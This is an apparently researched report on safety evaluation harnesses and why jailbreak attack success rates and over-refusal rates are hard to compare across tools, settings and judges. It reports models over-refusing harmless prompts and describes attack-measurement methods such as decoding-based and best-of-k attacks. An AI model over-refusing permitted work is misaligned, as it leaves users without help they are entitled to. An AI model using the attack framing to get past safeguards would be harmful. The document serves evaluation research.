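# Modular evaluation harnesses for AI safety benchmarks, and the difficulty of reproducing their numbers

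## What a safety evaluation harness does

A safety evaluation harness is software that tests how AI language models respond to harmful and borderline requests. It sends a set of prompts to a model, collects the answers, scores them and reports a result, such as the percentage of harmful requests the model carried out. The same code can run many models through many tests, so researchers do not have to write a new program for each combination.

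The models being tested are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or help with a violent crime. Despite this training, a model may carry out a request it should have refused, or it may refuse a harmless request because it looks harmful, which researchers call over-refusal. The measured rates of both failures depend heavily on small choices about how the test runs.

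### Two prompts through the pipeline

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test set that suits this purpose because most of its prompts come in pairs. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, each a single question in English. The researchers wrote the unsafe prompts by changing safe ones as little as they could. In one pair, the safe prompt is about killing a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and the unsafe one is about killing a person.

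A harness starts by reading each prompt from the dataset as an item, usually a row with the question and a note of what the testers want. In *Inspect*, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a dataset is typically a table with an input column for the prompt, which is the only part the model receives, and a target column for the expected answer or grading guidance.

The harness may then add a system prompt, which contains instructions that a developer or deployer places before the user's message, for example to be helpful and to decline anything dangerous. Many runs have no system prompt, and whether to use one is not always obvious, even for a single model. Meta dropped the original system prompt of its Llama 2 chat model after Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticised how often the model refused safe requests. Röttger and colleagues ended up testing the model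 with and without that prompt.

A language model reads one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so the harness uses a chat template to turn the list of messages into that sequence. The template inserts markers to show where the system prompt ends, where the user's turn begins and where the answer should start. Different model families are trained with different markers, so the harness needs the right template for each. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 models with publicly downloadable weights, using each model's own template if it had one and a common fallback otherwise.

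The model generates its answer one token at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. Under greedy decoding, which evaluators usually request by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, the software always takes the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and the temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. Each new token is added to the sequence, and the process repeats until the model produces a stop marker or reaches the harness's limit on answer length in tokens. An answer cut off by this limit reaches the scoring stage incomplete.

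A judge then labels each answer. The judge can be a list of phrases to search for ("I cannot", "I'm sorry"), a classifier trained for the task, a general language model with grading instructions, or a person. For the question about the Python process, Röttger and colleagues distinguish full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Partial refusal covers the common case where a model declines and then answers anyway.

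For the question about killing a person, the judge needs rules for deciding whether the model did something harmful. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing whether models carry out harmful requests, provides a set. A vague or very short answer does not count as harmful. An answer that includes harmful content counts even if it carries a warning. A clear attempt that fails, such as malicious code with a bug, also counts, because the framework is meant to measure whether the model's safety training worked, separately from its skill at the task.

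Finally, the harness aggregates the labels. For harmful prompts, the usual figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts for which the judge finds the unwanted behaviour. For harmless prompts, it is the over-refusal rate. Reporting only one can mislead, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect ASR of zero but is useless.

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes many harmless ones resembling unsafe instructions. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of the benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the toxic ones. Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%, and Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032. With so small a sample, a standard 95% interval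 runs from roughly −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship could still exist, but nobody should infer one rate from the other.

A trade-off may still exist within a single model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training a model more strongly against toxic prompts can make it refuse more harmless prompts that resemble them. A comparison between models from different developers could easily miss this effect, because the models differ in many other ways.

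### The attack success rate, exactly

Mazeika and colleagues define ASR as follows:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $y$ is a harmful behaviour, and $g$ is a method that produces $N$ test prompts, $x_1$ to $x_N$, meant to elicit it. The simplest $g$ sends the harmful request unchanged. The model under test is $f$, and $f_T(x_i)$ is the $T$-token text it generates for prompt $x_i$. The judge is a classifier $c$ that takes the text and the behaviour and returns 1 if the text exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average of the $N$ outputs is the share of prompts that elicited the behaviour.

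The left-hand side contains the behaviour, the method and the model, but the value also depends on $T$ and $c$, so an ASR without a token count and a named judge is, strictly, incomplete. The system prompt and chat template belong to $f$, since they determine what the model reads. Mazeika and colleagues assume greedy decoding for efficiency, which makes $f_T(x_i)$ one definite text instead of a random draw. The run configuration consists of the model, dataset, system prompt, chat template, decoding settings, token limit and judge.

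An invented example shows how much one of them can matter. One model answers the same ten harmful prompts in two runs, both with greedy decoding and a judge that applies the rules above. The first run stops each answer at 50 tokens, and the second allows up to 512.

| Number of prompts | What the model writes | Verdict at 50 tokens | Verdict at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A refusal, and nothing else | 0 | 0 |
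| 1 | Harmful content from the first sentence | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | About 80 tokens of general background, then harmful content | 0 | 1 |
| **ASR** | | **10%** | **40%** |

The model is the same in both runs, and in principle so are the first 50 tokens of every answer, but the judge had less text to assess in the first run. If the 50-token limit stays and the judge is replaced with a phrase list that counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, the score goes back up to 40%, because general background contains no refusal. Two runs can therefore produce the same score while counting different things. The number of tokens also affects scores in real runs. Mazeika and colleagues found that it could change ASR by up to 30% under phrase matching, and they fixed it at 512.

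### Benchmark and harness

A benchmark is data plus a scoring rule, and a harness is the software that runs it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between an "evaluation", which is a set of tasks, and an "evaluation framework", which is a software library for querying models, handling errors and logging results. Usage varies considerably, and "harness" has a second meaning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness, which runs tests and grades the results, from the agent harness, which lets a model use tools and act over many steps. Only the evaluation harness matters for the pipeline above.

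XSTest shows why it is useful to distinguish a benchmark from the software that runs it. The benchmark consists of 450 prompts and a rule for what counts as a refusal. In the original study, three of the authors labelled the answers by hand, with two annotations for each prompt. Inspect Evals includes a version of XSTest for the Inspect framework. A user types one command with the names of the test and a model, and the software finds the code for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o judges the answers unless the user picks another model, following instructions based on the original paper.

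The headline number also changes, because Röttger and colleagues report full and partial refusals separately, while Inspect Evals adds them into one refusal rate. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. With the same labels, the combined rate would be 59.6%. Both figures are legitimate, and either would appear in a table as the XSTest result.

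Some projects combine a benchmark with a harness. HarmBench, for example, contains 510 harmful behaviours and the pipeline for running them. By contrast, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, as an "orchestration" library. It aims to run any benchmark on any model, without prescribing which benchmarks matter. Each benchmark has a recommended default configuration, which users can change.

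### Why shared harnesses arose

Before 2024, researchers who studied how to make models misbehave mostly built their own tests. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed ten papers on the subject and found at least nine distinct evaluation set-ups.

| Set-up | Harmful test items | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | One broad behaviour (offensive text), plus three tasks of other kinds | Trained classifier and rules |
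| B | AdvBench | Phrase matching |
| C | 43 broad categories of harm | GPT-4, given the answer and a description of the behaviour |
| D | 40 behaviours | People |
| E | 50 behaviours from AdvBench | GPT-4, given the prompt, the answer and the description |
| F | 42 behaviours | GPT-4, given the prompt and the answer |
| G | AdvBench | An OpenAI GPT model, given the prompt and the answer |
| H | 100 behaviours | Trained classifier (RoBERTa-large) |
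| I | 390 behaviours | ChatGLM, another language model, given the answer and the description |

AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, appears in three rows, each with a different judge. So papers could use the same data and still report percentages that meant different things. The papers also rarely compared the same methods, so their results couldn't be compared indirectly through shared baselines. Mazeika and colleagues called the results "essentially incomparable" across papers.

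They were introducing their own standard, so they had some incentive to stress the disorder. But anyone can check the list against the papers, and their token-length measurement shows that at least one setting earlier work had not standardised affects results enough to matter. We cannot tell from the list alone how much the nine set-ups' results would differ for the same model. To address this disorder, they standardised the test set, the token limit and the judge, then ran 18 methods of eliciting harmful behaviour against 33 models and defences under those conditions.

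Another reason to share code was to save labour. Biderman and colleagues compare benchmarking to a game of telephone, because other groups rewrite a released benchmark to fit their own models and software, and details get lost along the way. They cite one team's experience that a single test of social bias, BBQ, took many researcher-hours to implement well. With a common library, somebody does that work once, others can inspect it, and researchers can report the task and software version they used.

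*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, lists safety harnesses including JailbreakBench, where users specify the system prompt, chat template and scoring function, and WalledEval, which has more than 35 safety benchmarks. *DeepSight* (2026) presents DeepSafe, which has over 20 safety datasets and separate modules for loading models, judging answers and summarising results. The paper also says that safety evaluation lacks standardised protocols, two years after HarmBench was introduced to provide one. This may be because a harness standardises results only among people who use it with the same settings, and each new harness has its own defaults.

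Users of evaluation harnesses include AI laboratories, government institutes and academics. Anthropic says that it and its customers use them in developing AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute built Inspect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, recommends frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot to outside evaluators. Its guidance deals mostly with tests of model capabilities and leaves tests of safeguards, including automated refusal tests, for possible future publications. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments in January 2026 on draft guidance for companies that develop or deploy AI systems and for third-party evaluators, noting that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Academics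 run automated pipelines that produce too many answers to read by hand. Al Hasan and Biswas, for example, collected over 7.1 million prompt–response pairs and about 14.3 million verdicts from judge models.

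## How model and dataset registries are built

A registry is a table that maps a short name to the code and settings for a model, dataset or judge. It lets a harness reuse the same code for every combination of model and dataset, because all dataset entries supply prompts in the same form and all model entries accept them in the same way. With 10 models and 20 datasets, 30 pieces of code cover 200 combinations, and adding an eleventh model takes only one more piece.

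### From a name to a run

The user of an invented harness might write this configuration file:

```yaml
models: [model-a, model-b]
datasets: [harmful-100, harmless-100]
judge: refusal-check
token_limit: 512
```

The file works only because the harness's developers have already registered all five names it contains. Registering a name links it to a factory (a function that builds the named object) and often to default settings.

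| Name | What the factory builds | Defaults stored with the name |
|---|---|---|
| model-a | A model that runs locally from downloaded weights | The developer's recommended system prompt; temperature 0.7 |
| model-b | A connection to a model on a company's servers | None |
| harmful-100 | A list of 100 harmful requests | No system prompt; temperature 0 |
| harmless-100 | A list of 100 harmless requests | None |
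| refusal-check | A language model with grading instructions | The text of the instructions |

When the run starts, the harness looks up each name and calls its factory. The factory for model-a loads the weights into memory, while the one for model-b only prepares a connection. Both return an object with the same function, often called `generate`, which takes a prompt and returns an answer. The dataset factories return lists of items, each with an identifier and a prompt. The main program goes through every model, dataset and prompt, gets an answer and passes it to the judge. It contains no code for any specific company's model or file format. This example produces four runs and 400 answers.

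DeepScan, a companion to DeepSafe that examines a model's internal activity, follows this pattern closely. As *DeepSight* describes it, the model registry stores factories under the names of model families, such as qwen3 and llama3, and every lookup returns an object with the same `generate` function. DeepScan's main program, the runner, first checks that the registries contain every name in the configuration file. It then loads the model once and runs all the requested tests on it, which avoids reloading a large model for each test.

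*SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) applies the pattern to fine-tuning, which is further training on data such as a customer's own. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. A researcher adds a dataset by supplying the file, adding a name to a list and registering its settings. Some names also determine what is mixed into the data. `SST2_LOW_HARM` is a sentiment-classification dataset with a small proportion of harmful examples added, so choosing that name also sets the proportion.

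A common interface doesn't make every combination possible. EleutherAI's lm-eval lets a test request either newly generated text or the probability that the model assigns to a given text. Biderman and colleagues point out that many company APIs don't return probabilities, so tests that rank fixed answers by probability can't run on those models. Most safety tests avoid this problem because they judge generated text, but they have other compatibility problems. Hong, Wu and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025) built a modular platform called PromptSecurity and tested 11 models on 100 harmful queries, under 21 attack settings and 10 defence settings. All combinations would have produced 231,000 answers, but they released 166,200. The gap is probably due to attacks that need a model's weights, which company APIs don't provide.

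### What an entry contains

Harnesses differ in how much a single registered name covers. DeepSafe, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, registers models, datasets and evaluators (its term for judges) separately. The user specifies the model, dataset and parameters in a single file written in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. The runner generates and saves the answers, an evaluator judges them, and a summarizer turns the verdicts into a report. Dataset loaders convert every source format into identifiers, prompts and reference answers, and a generic loader lets users add their own files.

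DeepSafe's runner also skips answers it has already generated, so an interrupted run can resume. This saves time and money, but a user who edits the settings halfway through should check which answers came from the old settings.

In Inspect and lm-eval, each registered name refers to a task, which combines a dataset with a way of prompting the model and a way of scoring the result. In Inspect, the prompting part consists of one or more solvers. The simplest solver sends the prompt and collects the answer, and others make the model reason step by step or criticise its own work. The UK AI Security Institute's introductory example chains all three, so a task can include a chance for the model to revise its answer. In a safety test, that could plausibly turn some harmful answers into refusals.

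Inspect's command-line tool finds each task by its `@task` decorator. The user specifies the model separately, by provider and name, as in `openai/gpt-4o`. Inspect has built-in support for over 20 providers and for models run locally.

An lm-eval task is usually a YAML file that specifies the data source, the prompt template, the type of request and the metric. One file can inherit from another. The file for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, has three lines that point to the file for the easier ARC set and change the task's name and the subset of data. This saves copying, but editing the prompt in the easier set's file changes both tests.

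*AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich for testing how well models resist attempts to elicit harmful answers. The toolbox has four modules, for datasets, models, attack methods and evaluation. Every dataset returns conversations in the same format, a list of messages labeled by role, such as user or assistant. The judges are in a companion package, JudgeZoo, which also works on its own. The developers had noticed that new papers often used purpose-built code instead of existing frameworks, and they thought judging was the part researchers were most likely to share.

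Some harnesses run other harnesses. SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, has a component that writes the user's settings to a YAML file, uploads it and runs Inspect tasks in a container, which packages a program with the software it depends on. Users who don't choose a container image get the default one, with whichever version of Inspect it contains.

Hawk, a tool from the AI evaluation organisation METR, takes a list of tasks, agents and models and runs every combination. METR's *Running Evaluations* tells users to declare every model that a test may call, including those that grade the answers. This is useful because a grading model specified inside a task is easy to overlook. Wrapping one harness in another saves work but adds a second set of default settings.

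### Which default wins

The invented configuration file doesn't set a temperature or system prompt, so the harness has to get both from the registry. For model-a on the harmful requests, the registry holds two conflicting values for each setting.

| Rule | System prompt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| The model entry wins | The developer's recommended prompt | 0.7 |
| The dataset entry wins | None | 0 |
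| The user must choose | The run stops until the user sets one | The run stops until the user sets one |

The dataset entry for the harmless requests has no defaults, so model-a's own defaults apply under either of the first two rules. If dataset defaults override model defaults, model-a answers the harmful requests with no system prompt at temperature 0, and the harmless ones with its developer's prompt at temperature 0.7. The harness would then print an attack success rate and an over-refusal rate side by side for "model-a", although the two were measured under different settings.

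Some settings belong with the model and others with the dataset. Chat templates belong with the model because they differ between model families. However, *AdversariaLLM* reports that some models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, came with wrong templates, end-of-turn tokens or length settings, so corrected versions had to be stored. Token limits fit better with the dataset because a benchmark's designers may have fixed the limit as part of the measurement, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they set HarmBench's limit at 512 tokens.

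It is harder to decide whether the model entry or the dataset entry should set the system prompt. If the model entry sets it, each model gets the instructions its developer recommends, and the results describe something close to the product as shipped. If the dataset entry sets it, all models get the same instructions, but a model may have had its safety training under a different prompt. *AdversariaLLM* warns that such a model could look robust and overcautious under its training prompt, and less so under another. A company testing its own chatbot would instead want to use the prompt its customers will get.

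Evaluation harnesses handle default and conflicting settings differently. In lm-eval, the defaults sit in the task file, and when one task file inherits from another, its own settings override the inherited ones. DeepScan lets a user override the dataset for one test while keeping the run's general setting for the others. The description of DeepSafe gives no order of precedence for system prompts or decoding settings. AdversariaLLM requires users to set quantization explicitly, because storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory can affect how well the model resists attacks.

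SafeTuneBed stores defaults for each pair of defence method and dataset, so two defences tested on the same data may train with different settings. This is defensible, since a method may need particular settings to work at all. Hossain and colleagues say their design leaves no hidden settings, and anyone can read the settings in the code. But a reader who sees only the names in a results table won't know that the settings differed.

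A harness can reduce the confusion by saving the resolved configuration, meaning the values it used after applying every default and override. A copy of the user's file isn't enough, because the four lines above would not show whether model-a ran at 0 or 0.7.

### One judge per benchmark, or one judge for all

A harness can either keep each benchmark's own scoring method or apply a common judge to everything. DeepSafe supports both. For benchmarks such as HarmBench and BeaverTails, it includes the official scoring scripts, so that results follow the original protocol. Users can instead choose ProGuard, a judge model trained on 87,000 safety examples. *DeepSight* presents ProGuard as more accurate than general-purpose models, but this is not an independent assessment, because ProGuard is part of the toolkit the paper introduces.

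A benchmark's native scorer should make new results comparable with those in its original paper. With a common judge, a 10% attack success rate on one dataset and 20% on another at least come from the same grader. But benchmarks define success differently. A common judge that counts only answers useful to a criminal might reject buggy malicious code, which HarmBench counts as a success, and the result would still appear in the HarmBench column. Experiments described later in this report measure how often judges disagree.

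To make the original methods easier to use, JudgeZoo implements 13 judges from earlier work behind one interface. It warns users when their choices differ from the published set-up, for example when they pick a different language model to do the grading. A warning is probably better than a ban because companies retire models, and a ban would eventually make some judges impossible to run.

A harness can use more than one judge, since it can rescore saved answers without querying the model again. AdversariaLLM files scores under the name of the judge that produced them, so a single answer can have several scores. Hong and colleagues ran three automated judges in their experiments. Reporting the native score next to a common one takes little compute compared with generating the answers again, and it lets readers see how much of a difference between two results comes from the grader.

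### Prescribed benchmarks, or any benchmark

Unlike lm-eval, some harnesses come with a fixed list of tests; Biderman and colleagues give HELM and OpenCompass as examples. A fixed list makes it harder to pick only the tests on which a model does well, but it also lets developers tune their models to those tests. Biderman and colleagues describe people fine-tuning models to match the answer format of a public leaderboard, including the separator tokens used by particular versions of lm-eval, without improving the abilities the leaderboard was meant to measure.

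lm-eval is not neutral about how to run a test, and its maintainers use a priority list to choose the defaults:

1. If the people who train models widely agree on a procedure, use it.
2. Otherwise, use the official implementation, if there is a clear one.
3. Failing that, use a procedure on which the people who evaluate models widely agree.
4. If several implementations are common, pick one of them, preferably one from papers by model trainers.

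Biderman and colleagues put trainers first for mostly practical reasons, even though they also complain that model developers in effect grade their own work and use evaluations as advertisements. Trainers are harder to persuade than evaluators, and many don't release the models behind their published numbers, so anyone who wants a comparable result has to copy their procedure. Trainers also tend to find out first how to get good results from new models. These reasons are decent for a test of ability, where a poor set-up can hide what a model can do, but weaker for a safety test, because a developer has an interest in a procedure that makes its model look safe.

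Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, started out closer to a curated list. It launched in May 2024 as a set of examples and grew to more than 120 evaluations. Contributors sent in their code, and the maintainers put every submission through a long quality check before accepting it, but they found they couldn't keep this up. Since 8 May 2026, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, new tests have had to stay in their authors' own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists them in a register. Most quality checks no longer block a submission, and the maintainers plan to show users the results instead. This makes it easier to publish a safety test, but users now have to do more to judge its quality.

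### The same name, different prompts

A registry maps each name to a dataset only within its own harness, so the same name may load different prompts in another harness.

| Benchmark | Where the number comes from | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Mazeika and colleagues | 510, of which 400 are textual |
| HarmBench | *AdversariaLLM* | 520 |
| StrongREJECT | *AdversariaLLM* | 313 in the full version, 60 in the small one |
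| StrongREJECT | The `inspect_evals` package | 324 |
| StrongREJECT | The `inspect_harbor` package | 150 |
| XSTest | Röttger and colleagues | 450 |
| XSTest | The `inspect_evals` package | 250 |

The figures for the two packages come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests that run in Inspect. Some of the differences are easy to explain. The 250 prompts listed for XSTest match the number of safe prompts in the benchmark, so that task seems to measure over-refusal and leave out the unsafe prompts. The `inspect_harbor` version of StrongREJECT is listed as an agent test that runs in a sandbox, rather than a single question and answer.

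The 520 prompts for HarmBench are harder to account for, because they match neither the full set nor the textual part. The number may be a mistake, since the same paper counts seven datasets in its abstract and six in the main text. A reader can't tell from the paper whether the error is in the prose or in the data that the toolbox loads.

Subsets cause the same problem. In one experiment, AdversariaLLM used only the HarmBench requests that don't involve copyright. Suppose a model carries out 60 of 300 non-copyright requests and none of 100 copyright requests. Its attack success rate is 20% on the subset and 15% on all 400, and either number could appear in a table under "HarmBench".

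Contents can also change between versions of a single harness, as happened in lm-eval with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Versions before 0.4.0 compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer, while the benchmark's original method compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Biderman and colleagues tested Mistral-7B both ways and got 48.3% with the full text and 58.6% with the letters. A researcher who updated the software between two runs could therefore have seen a gain of about 10 points with the same model and questions. MMLU doesn't measure safety, but the same thing could happen to any task.

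### Pinning and version numbers

The usual remedy is to pin, or fix, the exact version of a model, dataset or software package used in a run. Researchers can pin code to a commit, which is a saved state of a project in Git, the standard version-control software. Git identifies each commit by a 40-character string computed from its contents and history, so any change to the code produces a new string.

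Pinning is simple for one test but difficult for a collection, because two tests may need different versions of the same library and a single installation can't satisfy both. The maintainers of Inspect Evals moved to the register partly because they ran into this conflict. Each externally hosted test now has its own installation, so an update to one can't break another.

Each entry in the Inspect Evals register is a YAML file that lists a test's name, repository and commit. Inspect Evals automatically checks that the repository is public, that the commit exists and is given in its full 40-character form, and that no other test uses the name. Claude, an AI model, then reviews the code for new entries and important changes. It checks whether the tasks look runnable, whether the description matches what the code does, and whether there are security problems. Human maintainers can overrule its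 objections. To run a test, users download the code at the listed commit.

These checks cover the code more thoroughly than the data. *About the Register* requires external assets to be pinned, but the user guide doesn't list this requirement or describe any automated check for it. A test with a fixed commit could therefore pass the checks and still download the newest version of a dataset each time it runs.

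Models are the other weak point. The minimal example in METR's documentation pins the Inspect Evals code to an exact commit but identifies the model only as `gpt-4o-mini`. An example command in Inspect's documentation uses a model name ending in "latest", which presumably refers to a different model once the company releases a newer one. Both are teaching examples, not recommended practice for published research, but they show that a configuration file can pin one part exactly and leave another loosely specified.

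Each lm-eval task has a version field, which researchers can report together with the score. The commit changes with every edit, even a corrected spelling mistake in a comment, while a new version number can show that the test itself has changed, provided somebody remembers to raise it. For each published result, the register records the commit on which it was run and the version of the test. That commit may be older than the one the register currently lists, because authors can update their code without repeating the experiment. A careful reader will check whether the two commits match before treating an old score as a target for a new run.

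The collection also has its own version numbers. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) came out on 25 September. A paper that mentions only "Inspect Evals" doesn't identify which release it used.

### What a run log stores

Besides pinning what goes into a run, a harness can log what happened. Inspect writes a log by default and comes with a viewer for reading individual answers. In lm-eval, the `--log_samples` option saves the answers and the score for each prompt. DeepSafe produces a readable report with summary tables and configuration details, as well as a file for further analysis. Saving by default is safer, because a user who forgot to turn logging on can only get the answers back by running the test again, possibly on a model that has changed since.

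AdversariaLLM stores more than most harnesses. Its log contains the settings for the model, dataset and attack method, the conversation, every answer, each judge's scores, and the time and computation used. It also stores the input's token IDs, the numbers that identify each token in the model's vocabulary. The list of these IDs is exactly what the model receives, including the system prompt and the chat template's markers.

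Logging token IDs is useful even when the log already contains the conversation, because some chat templates insert the current date. Two runs a week apart can have identical configuration files and messages, but the model will still read different text. Comparing the token IDs would reveal the difference. lm-eval's design makes such differences harder to see because it treats the model and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, as a single system that takes in ordinary text. This design makes new models easier to add, which is important for a library meant to run any model.

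Researchers can get token IDs only when they run the model themselves or control tokenization. With most commercial chat APIs, the company applies the chat template on its own servers, and the user never sees the result. AdversariaLLM focuses on models with downloadable weights, where this problem doesn't arise.

PromptSecurity's log is designed for auditing comparisons. It treats each result as a combination of five things: a model, an attack, a defence, a dataset sample and a judge. For each result, it records the prompt's identifier, the answer, the settings, the number of queries and the judge's configuration. If a model gives 20 harmful answers to 100 prompts both with and without a defence, the defence may seem to have done nothing. Comparing the answers by prompt identifier could show that it blocked 10 harmful answers and caused 10 new ones. Hong and colleagues found cases in which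 a defence turned a safe answer into a harmful one.

The judge's configuration needs the same care as the model's, since Hong and colleagues also found that HarmBench's judge could change its verdict on an identical answer when given a different description of the behaviour. Complete logs let other researchers look for such problems without paying to run the models again. As Biderman and colleagues note, saved answers remain useful even after a company withdraws the model that produced them.

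## When two safety scores can be compared

A complete log shows how a harness produced a score, but the reader still has to decide whether that score can be compared with another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide. It starts from the fact that people usually run a safety test of, say, 100 prompts to estimate something broader, such as how often a model would carry out harmful requests of a certain kind. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand.

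Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two scores can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the estimands (the quantities the scores are meant to measure) to be comparable. The second, measurement validity, requires each score to measure its own estimand well. In their medical example, 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, but the 65% is a two-year survival rate and the 40% is a three-year rate. This comparison lacks conceptual coherence, and enrolling more patients wouldn't help. If both rates covered three years but one hospital had failed to record some deaths, the problem would be measurement validity.

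### The estimand in symbols

Chouldechova and colleagues write a system's answer to a harmful prompt $P$ as $L(P;\phi)$. Here $L$ is the system under test and $\phi$ is its configuration, which includes the system prompt, temperature, decoding scheme and token limit. With one answer per prompt, the estimand is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(P;\phi);\,P) = 1\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of harmful requests the test is about, and $s$ is a perfect application of the rules for what counts as harmful. So $\alpha$ is the probability that a request drawn from that population gets a harmful answer. A harness has neither $\mathcal{D}$ nor $s$, so it estimates $\alpha$ with the ASR defined earlier, which uses a list of prompts in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge in place of $s$.

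The configuration appears in the formula for $\alpha$ because it is part of what the harness tests. Changing the system prompt changes the quantity being estimated, even if the model's weights stay the same. In the earlier registry example, model-a's attack success rate and over-refusal rate were therefore measured on two different systems.

Measurement validity depends on the prompts and the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they found one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly allowed. A high score on these prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. A judge that makes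 more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's can also give two equally safe models different scores.

The same reasoning applies to results broken down by type of harm. If a model has a higher ASR for fraud than for violence, the fraud prompts may just have been milder, since benchmark designers rarely match difficulty across categories. Chouldechova and colleagues think the comparison would make sense if each category's prompts reflected what people actually ask a deployed model.

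Whether a problem concerns coherence or validity depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. In the invented example with two token limits, the model scored 10% at 50 tokens and 40% at 512. The 10% measures harm well in the first 50 tokens but badly in complete answers. So evaluators have to state the estimand before anyone can apply the framework, and many don't. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

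### One try against best of k

Some evaluators collect one answer per prompt, while others use best of $k$, collecting $k$ answers and counting the prompt as a success if at least one is harmful. Papers often call this method "Top-1", although some use that label for the success rate of the single best attack prompt.

Suppose each answer to a prompt has probability $p$ of being harmful, independently of the others. The probability that one answer is harmless is $1-p$, and the probability that all $k$ are harmless is $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one harmful answer is therefore

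$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a success probability of $p = 0.01$ per try. The chance of at least one success then rises from 1% with one try to about 60% with 90, even though the model is no less safe on any single try.

A reader can't use this formula to convert a benchmark's one-try score into a best-of-$k$ score, because the score is an average over many prompts and the conversion depends on how $p$ varies between them. The three invented models below have the same one-try rate.

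| Model | Probability of a harmful answer, by prompt | One try | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 for every prompt | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| B | 0.2 for half the prompts, 0 for the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| C | 1 for a tenth of the prompts, 0 for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

For model A, the best-of-ten score is $1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$. For model B, it is $1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$ on half the prompts and zero on the other half, which averages 0.45. Model C behaves like a model under perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, where repeating a request gets the same answer. As the number of tries grows, each score approaches the share of prompts with any chance of success. A person who sends one random request faces the same risk with all three models, but a persistent attacker succeeds on many more prompts with model A.

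Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in real models. They ran 100 harmful prompts from the MaliciousInstruct dataset on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, using 49 decoding configurations from an earlier study by Huang and colleagues. They collected 49 answers to each prompt in each configuration, or 240,100 per model, and added runs at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0.

For the 13B model, the one-try rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Many prompts became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures, but others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-try average, but even a small chance per try adds up over 49 tries. The model moved from something like C in the table towards something like A. The 7B model's one-try rate rose more clearly with temperature,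 so the one-try rate doesn't stay flat for every model.

The result undercuts a comparison in Huang and colleagues' study. They reported an ASR of 89% for their own method, which varies the decoding settings, and 31% for GCG, an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful answers. But their method could succeed with any of 392 answers per prompt, while GCG had only one. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time. Their method may still be better, but these two percentages don't show that it is.

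A similar problem affects baselines. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attack methods with about 50 tries per prompt, and compared them with a baseline of sending each unchanged prompt once. On Llama 2 7B chat, the baseline scored 31% and the best method 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unchanged prompts 50 tries at temperature 2.0 and got 83%. They also used a different judge and probably a different temperature, so the extra tries may not explain the whole increase. Still, most of the 17 methods scored below 60% on this model, and it is hard to call them effective if repeating the unchanged prompt does better.

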